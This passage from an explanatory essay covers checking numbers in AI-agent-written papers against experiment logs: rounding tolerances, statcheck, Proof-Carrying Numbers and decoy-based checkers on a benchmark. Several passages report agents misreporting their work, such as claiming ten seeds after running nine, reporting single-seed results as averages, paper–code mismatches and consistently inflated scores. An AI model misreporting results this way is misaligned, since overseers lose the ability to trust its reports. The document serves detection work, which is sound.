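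In all this work, the researchers knew the answer was right and wanted to find the calculation behind it. An auditor doesn't know whether the claimed number is right, and if it is fabricated, every calculation that produces it is spurious.

### AggChecker

Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, built AggChecker for a task closer to auditing. It reads an article about a dataset and tries to find a database query that reproduces each number. For instance, a news article said that three players had received lifetime bans for repeated substance abuse. The corresponding query counts the rows with an indefinite ban and that reason. It returns four because someone had updated the data after the article came out.

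A query in AggChecker combines one of eight functions (such as a count, sum, average or maximum) with a column and a set of conditions. The datasets in the study allowed an average of 37.6 billion queries each. AggChecker uses words near the claim and patterns in the rest of the article to select tens of thousands of likely candidates, then runs only those and compares the results with the claimed number.

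With the setting the researchers chose, AggChecker gives a query that reproduces the reported number 999 times as much weight as an otherwise equally likely query that doesn't. It does this because most claims in published articles are true, so a match helps to identify the right query. In the tests, considering matches raised the share of claims for which the top-ranked query was correct from 10.7% to 53.1%.

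However, a wrong claim can also match a wrong query. The study covered 392 claims, of which about 48 were wrong. The final automatic version of AggChecker caught 70.8% of these errors, or about 34. It accepts a claim only if the most likely query reproduces the number, so the remaining 14 or so must have passed because a wrong query gave the claimed value. Some of those matches may not have been pure coincidence, because an author who makes a mistake may report the answer to a slightly different question. Many of the claims were also small whole numbers, which are easy to match.

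AggChecker appears to have missed more errors when it considered more queries. It caught 79.2% of the errors when it used only the best-matching query component from its keyword search for each claim, and 68.8% when it used 30, a difference of only about five claims. The larger search also produced fewer false alarms. This trade-off suits a tool for correcting mostly accurate articles better than an audit for fabricated results.

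### Which calculations should an auditor allow?

The auditor can start with a short list of formulas and reject everything else. For machine learning papers, a reasonable list might include the average and standard deviation over all seeds of one configuration, the difference between two such averages, and the relative change between them.

A short list of calculations can still cover most legitimate claims, because authors tend to repeat the same kinds. In Jo and colleagues' study, the three most common functions, columns and sets of condition columns in each article covered 90.8% of its claims on average. Goldman and colleagues found that 200 sentence patterns covered roughly half of their 3,163 training statements. But those statements came from a small artificial world, and research papers are likely to vary more.

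The wording of the claim should also determine which entries go into the formula. Cheng and colleagues had annotators match sentences in statistical reports to entries in this way. One sentence said that, for doctoral students, the proportion of support from research assistantships was "10 points higher" than from teaching assistantships. The annotators linked it to the two corresponding cells, 37.3% and 27.7%. The exact difference is 9.6 points, so the auditor also needs a rule for rounding derived values.

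Fixing the operands greatly reduces chance matches. For the invented 2.0-point improvement and the 50 evenly spread accuracies:

| Accuracies the auditor may subtract | Differences | Expected matches | Chance-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | 1,225 | 5.8 | 99.7% |
| One named in the claim and any other | 49 | 0.23 | 21% |
| Two named in the claim | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

With the bell-shaped accuracies described above, an invented 2.0-point difference between two named methods would match about 2% of the time, counting differences in either direction. That rate halves if the match must also have the same method ahead. The rate would be higher for methods with similar results.

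Sometimes a claim's wording identifies which result to check without naming the numbers used to calculate it. "Improves on the baselines by up to 2.0 points" means the *largest* improvement is 2.0 points. The auditor should calculate the largest improvement and compare it with the claim, which is a much stronger test than searching for any improvement of 2.0 points.

In the articles that Jo and colleagues studied, 30% of claims didn't state the function explicitly, and 29% shared a sentence with another claim. In these cases, a person may need to choose the formula. When people used AggChecker interactively and could correct its choice of query, they caught every error in six articles, though there were only three.

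For averages, the auditor should require all the seeds the paper says it used. If the auditor accepts any subset, including a single seed, five seeds allow 31 averages, some of which leave out the worst run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found papers that reported single-seed results as averages, and they quote a benchmark judge's finding that a paper claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

Software can also calculate the permitted averages before anyone writes the paper. Liu and colleagues describe a system that does this for its registry of results. It fills the paper's tables from the registry, and the writing agent can't change the stored values. For ten configurations with five seeds each, such a registry would hold 70 values per metric: 50 individual results, ten averages and ten standard deviations. An unrestricted search could average any five of those 50 results, which allows over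 two million combinations.

Auditors can also adapt the four-image test by requiring one formula to explain a whole column of numbers. Suppose a table lists a method's improvement on four datasets, and the log has accuracies for 49 other methods on each. If the auditor may choose a different baseline for every row, each invented improvement has about a 21% chance of matching, and all four will match about 0.2% of the time. If the same baseline must explain all four rows, the chance is about one in 40 million. That assumes the methods' results on different datasets are unrelated. Methods that do well on one dataset often do well on others, so the real chance is probably higher.

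Finally, the auditor should record every formula the program could try, including those it never reached because an earlier one matched. If formula *k* can produce *M*ₖ values, with a match window of width *w*ₖ and a density of *f*ₖ(*v*) at the claimed value, then

expected matches = Σ *M*ₖ × *w*ₖ × *f*ₖ(*v*),

where the sum runs over all the permitted formulas.

For example, "improves accuracy by 2.0%" could mean an increase of 2.0 percentage points, a relative increase of 2.0% or a 2.0% reduction in errors. If the claim could refer to any two of the 50 evenly spread accuracies, the expected numbers of matches for these readings are 5.8, 4.6 and 1.2, or nearly 12 in total. If the claim names both methods and says which one did better, an invented number has only about a 0.5% chance of matching under any of the three readings.

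## How wide should the tolerance be?

Widening the match window produces proportionally more chance matches, but a window that is too narrow excludes correct numbers, because results are rounded in papers but usually not in logs. The auditor needs a window that contains every logged value the author could honestly have rounded to the reported number, and as little else as possible.

### Half a unit of the last digit

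Rounding moves a number by at most half a unit in its last reported digit, so the search-anywhere check accepts entries within that distance of the claim. For a claim of 0.8749, the window runs from 0.87485 to 0.87495. A narrower window would reject some correctly rounded results, and a wider one would accept values that round to a different number.

There is some evidence that auditors gain little from a wider tolerance. In the sample of 211 results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had annotators label, this rule found a match for 208, including all 158 that the annotators could trace. A wider tolerance could have matched at most the other three, which the annotators judged unsupported. But the annotators also relied on rounding to decide which results were traceable, so the sample was unlikely to reveal correct results that the rule misses.

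### Ties and floating-point error

A logged 0.87485 is exactly halfway between 0.8748 and 0.8749. Many people learn at school to round such ties up, but Python and R are designed to round them to the nearest even digit, which here gives 0.8748. *Rounding in depth*, part of the documentation for the R package roundwork, shows that the rounding convention determines which ends of the window belong to it. An auditor rarely knows which convention the author used, so the safest choice is to include both ends.

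Accepting both roundings of a tie adds almost no chance matches when logged values have many decimals, because exact ties are then very rare. Ties are more common when logged values have few decimals. If entries have exactly one more decimal than the claim, about one in ten is a tie. On a test set of 400 examples, accuracy is always a multiple of 0.25%, so half of the possible scores are ties when the paper gives one decimal. For example, a score of 87.25% could appear as either 87.2% or 87.3%. Accepting both produces about 50% more chance matches on that test set, but rejecting either could reject an honestly reported result.

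Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so a number that looks like a tie is usually stored as a value slightly above or below it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues widen the window by one part in a billion to allow for these errors.

That is normally enough for double-precision numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Many machine learning programs use single precision, which holds only about seven. The closest single-precision number to 0.87485 is roughly 0.87484998. If the console prints 0.87485, an author may round it to 0.8749, but the unrounded copy in a JSON file will fall just outside the window. Widening the window by one part in a thousand would include this value and raise the expected number of chance matches by only 0.1%.

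### Truncation, missing zeros and percentages

Some authors cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, which turns 0.87496 into 0.8749. If a positive number was truncated, the original value lies between the reported number and one unit higher in its last digit, and the upper half of that range is outside the rounding window. Accepting both rounded and truncated values makes the window 1.5 units wide and produces 50% more chance matches.

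Applying the extra width to every paper is hard to justify, since the usual formatting functions in programming languages round. The auditor can instead look for signs of truncation. If an author truncates throughout, about half of the paper's numbers will fail to match their log entries, each by less than one unit, and the logged value will always be larger. The auditor can then shift the window without widening it.

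Authors may also drop a final zero and write 0.8750 as 0.875. The half-unit rule then gives a window ten times as wide, which still contains the correct entry but also about ten times as many chance matches. Converting text to numbers can drop the zero too, turning 3.50 into 3.5. For this reason, roundwork takes reported numbers as text unless the user supplies the number of decimals separately. If every other cell in a table column has four decimals, the auditor can reasonably treat 0.875 as 0.8750.

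The tolerance for a number in scientific notation also depends on its exponent. The last digit of 1.2 × 10⁻³ is in the 0.0001 place, so the window runs from 0.00115 to 0.00125. A program that counted only the one decimal place in "1.2" would accept anything within 0.05 of the reported number, including every logged value between 0 and 0.05.

For percentages, the program should convert the logged fraction before applying the window. A claim of 87.4% then matches fractions from 0.8735 to 0.8745. If the program rounded the logged fraction to one decimal, it would get 0.9 and miss the correct entry. Trying each entry both as logged and converted to a percentage handles differences in units, but it also lets a claim of 0.92% match an entry of 0.92 that means 92%. If the project always stores a metric as a fraction, the auditor should try only the converted value.

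### Logs with fewer digits than the paper

Sometimes the log is less precise than the paper. Suppose a console line gives an accuracy of 0.87 and the paper reports 0.8749. The entry lies outside the claim's window, but it could be a rounded copy of the same result.

To allow for this, the auditor can give the entry a window of its own. If the claim *v* has *d* decimals and the entry *u* has *e*, the two numbers are compatible when

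|*u* − *v*| ≤ 0.5 × (10^(−*d*) + 10^(−*e*)).

A tolerance wide enough to cover rounding in the log avoids rejecting a correct claim, but the resulting match is weak. An entry of 0.87 is compatible with about 100 four-decimal claims, from 0.8650 to 0.8750. If the claim is 0.8749, the entry supports only the first two decimal digits. The auditor should look for a more precise copy in another file and otherwise report that the match covers only two digits.

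Rounding twice can also make a reported number differ from its source. A program might measure 0.87446, print 0.8745 on the console and store the full value in a JSON file. An author who rounds the console value up will report 0.875, although the full value rounds to 0.874. The claim then matches the console line but not the JSON entry, so it helps to index both values.

### Why a fixed percentage works badly

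A simpler rule is to accept any entry within a fixed percentage of the claim, such as 5%. For a claim of 87.3, this gives a window from 82.94 to 91.67, which is 8.73 wide. The rounding window is 0.1 wide, so if entries are evenly spread, the 5% rule produces about 87 times as many chance matches.

| Rule for a claim of 87.3 | Accepted values | Chance matches relative to half a unit |
|---|---|---|
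| Half a unit | 87.25 to 87.35 | 1 |
| Half a unit or truncation | 87.25 to 87.40 | 1.5 |
| One unit either way | 87.20 to 87.40 | 2 |
| ±1% | 86.43 to 88.17 | 17 |
| ±5% | 82.94 to 91.67 | 87 |

The width of the tolerance matters even if the auditor compares the claim with only one entry. If that entry is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, an invented 87.3 matches it 0.25% of the time under the rounding rule and 22% of the time under the 5% rule. Real results cluster, which can make coincidental matches more likely. If accuracies follow a bell curve with an average of 87 and a standard deviation of 2, the 5% window around 87.3 contains about 97% of them. *ScientistOne* uses a 5% tolerance, but only on a log line that the program writing the paper has named.

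The same 5% rule is too strict for numbers reported to one significant digit. A result of 0.0044 correctly rounds to 0.004, but the two differ by 10% of the reported value. The rule accepts only values from 0.0038 to 0.0042, while values from 0.0035 to 0.0045 all round to 0.004. If the true values are evenly spread over that wider range, the rule rejects 60% of the correct claims.

The 5% window and the rounding window are equally wide when the claim equals ten units of its last digit, as in 1.0 or 0.010. The 5% window is too narrow for claims with one significant digit and too wide for almost all others. For an accuracy reported to three digits, it is between 10 and 100 times too wide. The widths differ because a fixed percentage scales with the size of the number, while rounding error depends on the place of the last reported digit.

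With a relative tolerance, whether a reported number matches a log entry can depend on how the author expresses it. An accuracy of 87.3% is the same result as an error rate of 12.7%, but a 5% relative tolerance allows 4.4 percentage points either way for the accuracy and only 0.6 for the error rate. The window for rounding to one decimal place is 0.05 points either way for both.

Copying mistakes are probably common. According to *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024), a critique of a program that checks statistics in psychology papers, transmission errors are the most likely source of inconsistent results. But a generous percentage tolerance is a poor way to allow for them. If an author swaps two digits of 87.3, the 5% rule accepts 83.7 and rejects 78.3. Both numbers are wrong as printed, so the check should reject both and leave a person to decide whether they are typing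 errors.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Different kinds of number may need different rules. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes attaching a matching policy to each number that a chatbot takes from a database. The database supplies each value with an identifier, which the chatbot must attach to the number it writes. A separate program then compares the written number with the database value and displays a verification mark only if they agree under the policy.

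There are four kinds of policy (the last two examples are invented):

| Policy | Condition for a match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The values are equal | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | The values agree after rounding to a set number of decimals | 6 for 5.7, with no decimals |
| Alias | The values agree after an approved change of scale | 12 thousand for 12,000 |
| Tolerance | The difference is within a set limit, and the text says "about" or similar | "about 5.5" for 5.7, within 5% |

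The 5.7-to-6 example is about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. If the policy allows rounding to the nearest whole number, the program verifies a reported 6% against the database's 5.7%. Yet the paper's introduction uses the same two numbers as an example of a chatbot getting a figure wrong. Both treatments are defensible, because whether 6% is close enough depends on how much precision readers expect.

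The exact policy can flag a number that the chatbot has rounded correctly. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned 5.69201612823412, the chatbot wrote 5.69%, and the program displayed a warning. An auditor who required exact equality would reject most correctly rounded results in a paper.

The rounded policy is close to the half-unit rule, but it rounds both values to a number of decimals set by the policy instead of the claim. With zero decimals, it would accept a reported 6.0 for a logged 5.7, as long as the number had the right identifier. The half-unit rule would reject that match, since 6.0 implies a value between 5.95 and 6.05. When auditing a paper, it is better to take the precision from the claim because the author chose how many digits to report.

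The rule of allowing a wider tolerance only when the paper uses a word such as "about" is worth copying. A logged ratio of 1.9 supports a claim that a method is "about twice as fast" but contradicts a claim that it is "2.00 times" as fast.

Solatorio proves that a stricter policy can only remove numbers from the verified set. An auditor can therefore try policies from strictest to loosest and record the first one under which each claim matches. A claim that matches only within a 5% window deserves less confidence than one that matches under ordinary rounding.

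The paper also argues that its system can never mark a fabricated number as verified. The proof shows only that every verified number agrees with its database entry under the policy. A chatbot could still guess 5.7, attach the right identifier and pass. That is harmless for a reader who only needs the correct growth rate, but an auditor wants to know whether an experiment produced the number. The identifier reduces coincidental matches by limiting the comparison to one entry, but a policy with a wide tolerance would allow some of them again.

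### Rounding in differences and ratios

Proof-Carrying Numbers does not yet cover calculated values, where several rounding errors can combine. Suppose a table gives accuracies of 87.3% and 85.1%. The unrounded values lie between 87.25 and 87.35 and between 85.05 and 85.15. Their difference is smallest when the first is as low as possible and the second as high as possible:

- smallest difference: 87.25 − 85.15 = 2.1
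- largest difference: 87.35 − 85.05 = 2.3

Subtracting the printed numbers gives 2.2, but an author who subtracts before rounding may correctly report 2.1, 2.2 or 2.3. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the correct answer differs from 2.2 in a quarter of cases, and an auditor who accepted only 2.2 would reject all of them.

The full log usually removes most of this uncertainty. If the logged accuracies are 87.34 and 85.06, their difference is 2.28, which rounds to 2.3. The auditor can accept 2.3, or 2.2 if the author subtracted the rounded numbers in the table (87.3 and 85.1), but can reject 2.1. Accepting two values allows at most twice as many chance matches as accepting one, while accepting all three values in the range allows up to three times as many.

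For the ratio, the auditor again combines opposite ends of the two ranges:

- smallest ratio: 87.25 / 85.15 ≈ 1.0247
- largest ratio: 87.35 / 85.05 ≈ 1.0270

The relative improvement is therefore between 2.47% and 2.70%, and a paper could correctly report 2.5%, 2.6% or 2.7%.

Ratios of small numbers are much less certain. If a table shows error rates of 0.4% and 0.3%, the reduction appears to be 25%. But the unrounded rates could both be 0.35%, which would mean no reduction, or 0.45% and 0.25%, which would mean a reduction of 44%. An auditor therefore needs the unrounded entries to check whether a claimed 25% is right.

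When errors are small, the tolerance can be approximated without working out every combination of inputs. If the inputs *a* and *b* can be off by up to *h*ₐ and *h*_b, their difference can be off by up to *h*ₐ + *h*_b, and their ratio by a fraction of up to about *h*ₐ/|*a*| + *h*_b/|*b*|. An average of results rounded to the same number of decimals can be off by at most half a unit in the last decimal place, however many results there are.

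### How statcheck handles rounding

The program statcheck applies this method to published psychology papers. These papers often report a test statistic, such as *t*, its degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size), and a *p*-value. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the *p*-value, so statcheck can recalculate it and compare it with the reported one.

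Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, give the example "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05". A *t* of exactly 2.0 gives a *p*-value of .055, but the unrounded *t* could be anywhere between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives *p*-values from .0613 down to .0498. Statcheck accepts the result because part of that range is below .05. *Willingness to Share Research Data* describes an earlier check that made the same allowance for rounding.

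The program's source code, statcheck's *error_test.R*, shows the steps. For results with exact values, it does the following:

1. Subtract and add half a unit of the test statistic's last digit.
2. Calculate the *p*-value at both ends.
3. Round those two *p*-values to the number of decimals in the paper.
4. Report an error only if the paper's *p*-value is outside the resulting range.

The number of digits in the test statistic makes a large difference. The developers' own test cases, in statcheck's *tests/testthat/test-error.R*, include several versions of nearly the same result. Calculating the full ranges for them gives:

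| Reported statistic | Possible unrounded *t* | Accepted two-decimal *p*-values |
|---|---|---|
| *t*(28) = 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | .02 to .14 |
| *t*(28) = 2.2 | 2.15 to 2.25 | .03 and .04 |
| *t*(28) = 2.20 | 2.195 to 2.205 | .04 |

An author who drops the final zero from 2.20 can therefore turn an error into an accepted result. With "*t* = 2", the program accepts 13 different *p*-values, so a match is weak evidence that the reported one is correct. A match is also weak evidence when an auditor calculates a derived value from heavily rounded entries.

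This allowance seems to prevent most false alarms from rounding. Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Statcheck reported inconsistencies in 7.2% of the *p*-values it read, compared with 4.3% in the manual check. They traced the gap mainly to 11 values printed as ".000", which the program counts as errors, and 11 corrections for multiple testing, which it doesn't recognize. Widening the rounding window would be the wrong way to fix either problem.

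A correctly rounded number can still support a misleading claim. The statcheck manual describes a paper that calls a difference significant and reports *p* = .05, although the recalculated value is .054. The program accepts this because .054 rounds to .05. Similarly, an accuracy of 89.96% rounds to 90.0% but doesn't support a claim that a method "exceeds 90%". The auditor has to check claims about thresholds against the unrounded entry.

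### Repeating an experiment

All these rules assume that the author copied or calculated the number from recorded values. Copying involves no randomness, so the tolerance depends only on rounding. If the auditor repeats the experiment instead, the result may differ because of the random seed, the hardware or the evaluation itself, so the tolerance has to reflect how much results vary between runs.

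The auditor can estimate this by running the experiment several times under the original conditions. Let *m* be the average of *k* new results and *s* their standard deviation. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, a single honest result from the original experiment should fall within

*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

about 95% of the time. Here *t* comes from Student's distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom and allows for the uncertainty in *s*. The whole multiplier of *s* is about 5.0 for three runs, 3.0 for five and 2.4 for ten, so a few extra runs can make the tolerance much narrower.

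For example, five new runs might give accuracies of 87.1, 87.6, 87.5, 86.9 and 87.4. Their average is 87.3 and their standard deviation is 0.29, which gives a range from about 86.4 to 88.2. If the paper reports an average over several runs, the range should be narrower, because averages vary less. For an average over *n* runs, the auditor replaces the 1 under the square root with 1/*n*. With five original runs and five new ones, the range shrinks to about 86.8 to 87.8.

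The range for a single result is about 18 times as wide as the rounding window for 87.3, so using it to search a log would produce about 18 times as many chance matches where entries are evenly spread. The wide range does less harm when an experiment is repeated, because there is only one comparison, but plausible made-up numbers can still pass. If made-up accuracies follow the bell curve described earlier, with an average of 87 and a standard deviation of 2, about a third would fall within the range.

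*ScientistOne* includes an audit that follows a similar procedure. The researchers ran the scoring program five times on each submitted solution and accepted the paper's score if its relative difference from the average was within

max(1%, 3*s*/|*m*|).

When the noise exceeds the 1% minimum, a tolerance of three standard deviations would reject about 5% of honest single-run scores. This is more than the 0.3% of values that fall that far out on a bell curve, because the researchers estimated the standard deviation *s* from only five runs and a reported score has random variation of its own. In one case, a paper reported 3,311 and the new runs averaged 3,214, a difference of about 3% that was just outside the tolerance.

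The direction of such differences can also be informative. The audit found 13 papers whose main score differed from the new result by more than the tolerance, on the same metric and scale. In nine of them the gap was within 5%, which unreported variation between seeds might explain. But the published score was better in all nine, which would happen only once in 512 times if each difference were equally likely to go either way. Reporting the best run would produce this pattern without any fabrication, but a flat 5% tolerance would have hidden it.

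Repeated runs are useful only if they reproduce the original conditions. *ScientistOne* leaves one task out of its score check because the score includes execution time, which depends on the hardware. In another case, a program adjusted its settings only when an environment variable was absent. It scored 26.26 during the original search and 22.34 when the auditors ran it with the variable present. A tolerance wide enough to cover that 15% gap would accept almost any plausible score, so the auditor should restore the original conditions and run the program again.

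## How can the chance-match rate be measured on real logs?

An auditor can estimate the chance-match rate by putting numbers known to be wrong through the check and counting how many pass. This avoids the need for much of the information that the formulas require and an auditor rarely has, such as which log entries are copies of one another and which values a fabricator would choose.

A deliberately wrong value of this kind is a *decoy*. The auditor does the following:

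1. Take a claim from the paper and change its value, for example from 0.874 to 0.881.
2. Keep the surrounding words, the unit and the number of decimal places.
3. Run the same check on the same log.
4. Repeat this for many claims and calculate the share of decoys that pass.

That share is an estimate of the chance-match rate. Clusters, duplicates and training curves affect decoys much as they affect invented numbers, so the auditor doesn't have to model them. However, the program must check decoys in every way it checks real claims. If it can match a claim to the difference between two entries, it must also try such differences for decoys, or the measured rate will be too low.

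Suppose a paper contains 50 claims, each with one decoy, and 11 of the decoys match. The estimated rate is 22%, but with so few decoys the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. Using ten decoys per claim would narrow the range, but by less than 500 independent decoys would, because the decoys for one claim all fall in the same crowded or empty part of the log.

Researchers also plant errors to test other kinds of checker. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, planted 90 mistakes, six in each of 15 copies of papers, to see how many an AI checker would find. Decoy numbers are much easier to make than convincing mistakes, so a program can produce thousands of them.

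The chance-match rate should be measured on a real log, because a simulated one would probably leave out some of the irregularities found in experiment logs, such as settings that recur in hundreds of files. Astronomers made a similar choice in *The EXOD search for faint transients in XMM-Newton observations. Part II* (2025), where they added artificial X-ray bursts to real telescope observations to test a program that looks for such bursts. They used real observations instead of simulated ones because the program's main difficulties came from elusive instrumental effects and a complicated background.

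### Target-decoy searching in mass spectrometry

The best-known use of decoys is in protein research. To find out which proteins a sample contains, a laboratory cuts them into short chains called peptides and breaks these up in a mass spectrometer. The instrument records a pattern of masses, called a spectrum, for each peptide. A program compares each spectrum with a database of known peptides and reports the best match. Most of these programs report a match even when the correct peptide isn't in the database, so researchers need a way to tell how many matches are wrong.

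In *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications*, Elias and Gygi (2007) defended and refined a simple solution. Researchers add false peptides to the database, usually made by reversing or shuffling the real sequences. Any match to a decoy must be an error. If the decoys are as numerous as the real peptides and resemble them closely, a wrong match should be about equally likely to land on a decoy or a real peptide.

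For example, suppose 1,000 matches score above a cutoff, and 50 of them are to decoys. Then about 50 of the 950 matches to real peptides are probably wrong too, or roughly 5%. Researchers can raise the cutoff until the estimated error rate is low enough.

That percentage measures something different from the decoy pass rate in a log audit. Protein researchers estimate the share of *accepted matches* that are wrong, while an auditor who makes decoys by changing the values of claims estimates the share of *invented numbers* that the check would accept. A 1% decoy pass rate doesn't mean that 1% of the accepted claims are invented, because that share also depends on how many numbers the author invented.

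Elias and Gygi concluded that the method's main assumptions were reasonable and that it works best when real and decoy peptides compete in a single search. According to the more recent *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, the standard procedure has been rigorously proved to work under certain assumptions, but many laboratories use variants that may not satisfy them. For example, most train a program to re-rank the matches, which can make the error estimate unreliable. An auditor who uses decoys to set the rules of a check faces a similar risk, and should keep some decoys aside to test the finished version.

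### The Into the Unknown benchmark

Alfaqeeh and colleagues applied this approach to *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers. Lee and colleagues created it with ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, who proposed unpublished extensions of their own research in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a description of the required work, and had no time limit.

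A language model graded every submission four times against a list of criteria. The 21 submissions that passed all the integrity criteria came from three agents. The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which affected 90 submissions.

These verdicts depend partly on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. A program that compares numbers with files by fixed rules gives the same result every time, although it can test only a narrower question.

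The benchmark suits this kind of check because Lee and colleagues released each agent's working directory, including its result files. But the records were often incomplete. In 128 submissions, the judge found that required files or records, such as separate training logs for each seed, were missing or inadequate, so a correct number may have no entry to match.

### Comparing the words around a number

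Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker first indexes every number in the result files, with a short description of where it came from. The description is the chain of keys leading to the value in a JSON file, the column header and the first fields of the row in a CSV file, or the whole line in console output. The checker also stores the file path, which may contain the name of a method or dataset.

For each claim, the program collects the surrounding 160 characters of text. If the number is in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption instead. It then finds the entries that match the claim's value under the half-unit rounding rule, ignores those from bulk data, and scores the rest by how many words they share with the claim:

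score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|).

Here *C* is the set of content words around the claim, and *E* is the set of words in the entry's description and file path. The numerator is the number of words they share. The denominator lowers the score when either set is large, because large sets share words with almost everything.

Suppose the claim has eight content words, the entry has five, and they share two. Together they contain 11 different words, so the score is 2/√(11 × 8), or 0.21, which is above the required 0.12. With only one shared word, the score falls to 0.10 and the entry fails. If a long table caption gives the claim 16 words instead of eight, two shared words produce a score of only 0.11, which also fails.

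### Ten nearby decoys and one held back

A wrong value can still match an entry with a suitable description, especially if the log contains many similar results. To test for this, the program repeats the scoring with ten decoys for each claim. Each decoy keeps the claim's wording but changes its value by ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 or ±10 units of the last digit. For a claim of 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

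The program then compares the claim's best score with the best score of each decoy and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys).

With ten decoys, the lowest possible *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. One decoy with an equal or higher score raises it to about 0.18. The program *certifies* a claim only if *p* is at most 0.1 and the score is at least 0.12, so the claimed value must outscore all ten decoys.

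If an invented number is no different from its ten neighbors, each of the 11 values is equally likely to have the highest score, so the invented number should have it at most one time in 11, or about 9%. In practice the rate should be lower, because ties count against the invented number. Ties are likely when neighboring values come from similar records and have almost the same descriptions.

The researchers tested another decoy, seven units above the claim, which they did not use to calculate *p*. Its pass rate shows how often the finished checker accepts a wrong number.

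### How often the decoys passed

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this rate on 1,351 claims from the submissions they used during development. They also had people label 211 reported results, of which 158 were traceable to the right entry and 53 were not. The table shows what each version of the checker accepted:

| Rule | Held-back decoys accepted | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) | Traceable claims accepted (of 158) |
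|---|---|---|---|
| Any matching entry | 87.4% | 50 | 158 |
| Ignore bulk data | 71.7% | 48 | 158 |
| Ignore bulk data and require a score of 0.12 | 18.9% | 8 | 95 |
| Outscore all ten decoys, with no minimum score | 3.8% | 16 | 104 |
| Minimum score and decoy test together | 1.3% | 7 | 78 |

Another table in the paper gives the first decoy rate as 88%, although 87.4% rounds to 87%.

The search-anywhere check (first row) accepted wrong numbers almost as often as reported ones. Requiring a minimum score reduced the share of accepted decoys the most, from 71.7% to 18.9%. Adding the decoy test then cut the rate to 1.3%, or about 18 of the 1,351 decoys.

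When the program used only the decoy test, 3.8% of the held-back decoys passed. This is below the theoretical maximum of 9%, as expected if ties are common. In a looser version, which allowed one of the ten decoys to score as high as the claim, 8.7% passed, below the theoretical maximum of 18%.

These rates are less certain than the count of 1,351 decoys implies, because the claims came from only nine submissions and decoys from the same submission share a log. One unusually large or repetitive log could shift the average. The sample also excludes the largest projects, and other fields may record their results differently. The 87.4% figure is therefore an estimate for this benchmark, and an auditor should measure the rate again on each new log.

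The 87.4% combines claims with two significant digits and claims with many more, so an auditor can learn more from a separate rate for each number of digits.

### What people found when they checked the claims

Decoys show how the checker handles invented numbers, but not how often it is right about actual claims. To measure that, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. The annotators saw each number in context, along with the checker's three highest-ranked entries, and could look through other files. They couldn't see the checker's verdict.

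They judged that 47 of the 53 unsupported results came from the wrong source. Another 45 numbers weren't results; most were settings or extraction errors.

The researchers finalized the strict version of the checker before anyone labeled a claim. They labeled 184 numbers from one group of submissions as a development test, then 72 from new submissions as a held-out test. The search-anywhere check accepted 95% of the unsupported claims in the development test and 87% in the held-out test. These rates are close to the decoy rate, although they come from labeled claims rather than decoys.

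The strict checker was much more reliable. People judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable, or 92%. In the held-out sample, they judged 27 of 29 certified claims traceable.

The checker also missed most of the correct claims. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that it certified only 34% of traceable claims in the held-out submissions. People could trace 19 of the 31 held-out claims it didn't certify, and 61 of 95 in the development sample. A claim that fails the strict check therefore needs a closer look, but it is more likely to be correct than not.

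The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. For 13, the checker found the right entry, which outscored every decoy, but the score was slightly too low. This typically happened in sentences with several numbers, where most of the words described something else. For another six, neighboring decoys scored as well as the right entry because the log contained a dense grid of similar results. For the remaining 18, the checker ranked another entry above the right one.

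The human labels have weaknesses too. Both annotators were on the research team. On the 48 held-out claims that both labeled, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 before the first annotator changed four labels that conflicted with the written rules, though the second annotator had independently chosen the revised label in all four cases.

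The first annotator also relabeled 20 earlier claims and gave the same answer for only 15. All five changes were toward "wrong source", so the original labels may have been too generous, in which case the true share of correct certifications is somewhat below 92%.

### Why the decoy test didn't improve precision

With the minimum score alone, people could trace 95 of the 103 claims that passed, or 92%. With the decoy test added, they could trace 78 of 85, also 92%. The test had removed 17 traceable claims and only one unsupported claim. By that measure it did more harm than good, but it also removed 93% of the held-back decoys that had met the minimum score.

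A number copied from the log is more likely to outscore its decoys than an invented one, even if the paper attributes it to the wrong result. Suppose a paper reports the baseline's accuracy of 0.8744 as the accuracy of the proposed method. The log contains 0.8744 under a key such as "test_accuracy", which shares words with the claim. Nearby values used as decoys, such as 0.8742 and 0.8746, probably don't appear under a similar key, so the copied number outscores them. The decoy test therefore shows that the value stands out in this log, but not that the paper attributes it to the right method.

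An invented value does not come from the log. If 0.8744 matches a suitable entry by luck, nearby values such as 0.8742 or 0.8746 may well match one too, in which case the claim fails.

Most of the unsupported claims that met the minimum score seem to have been misattributed, so the decoy test had little to remove. Alfaqeeh and colleagues keep both requirements because the decoy test would matter much more for an agent that invented results. An auditor concerned only about copying errors could drop the decoy test and certify more correct claims.

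### Were the unsupported numbers copied or invented?

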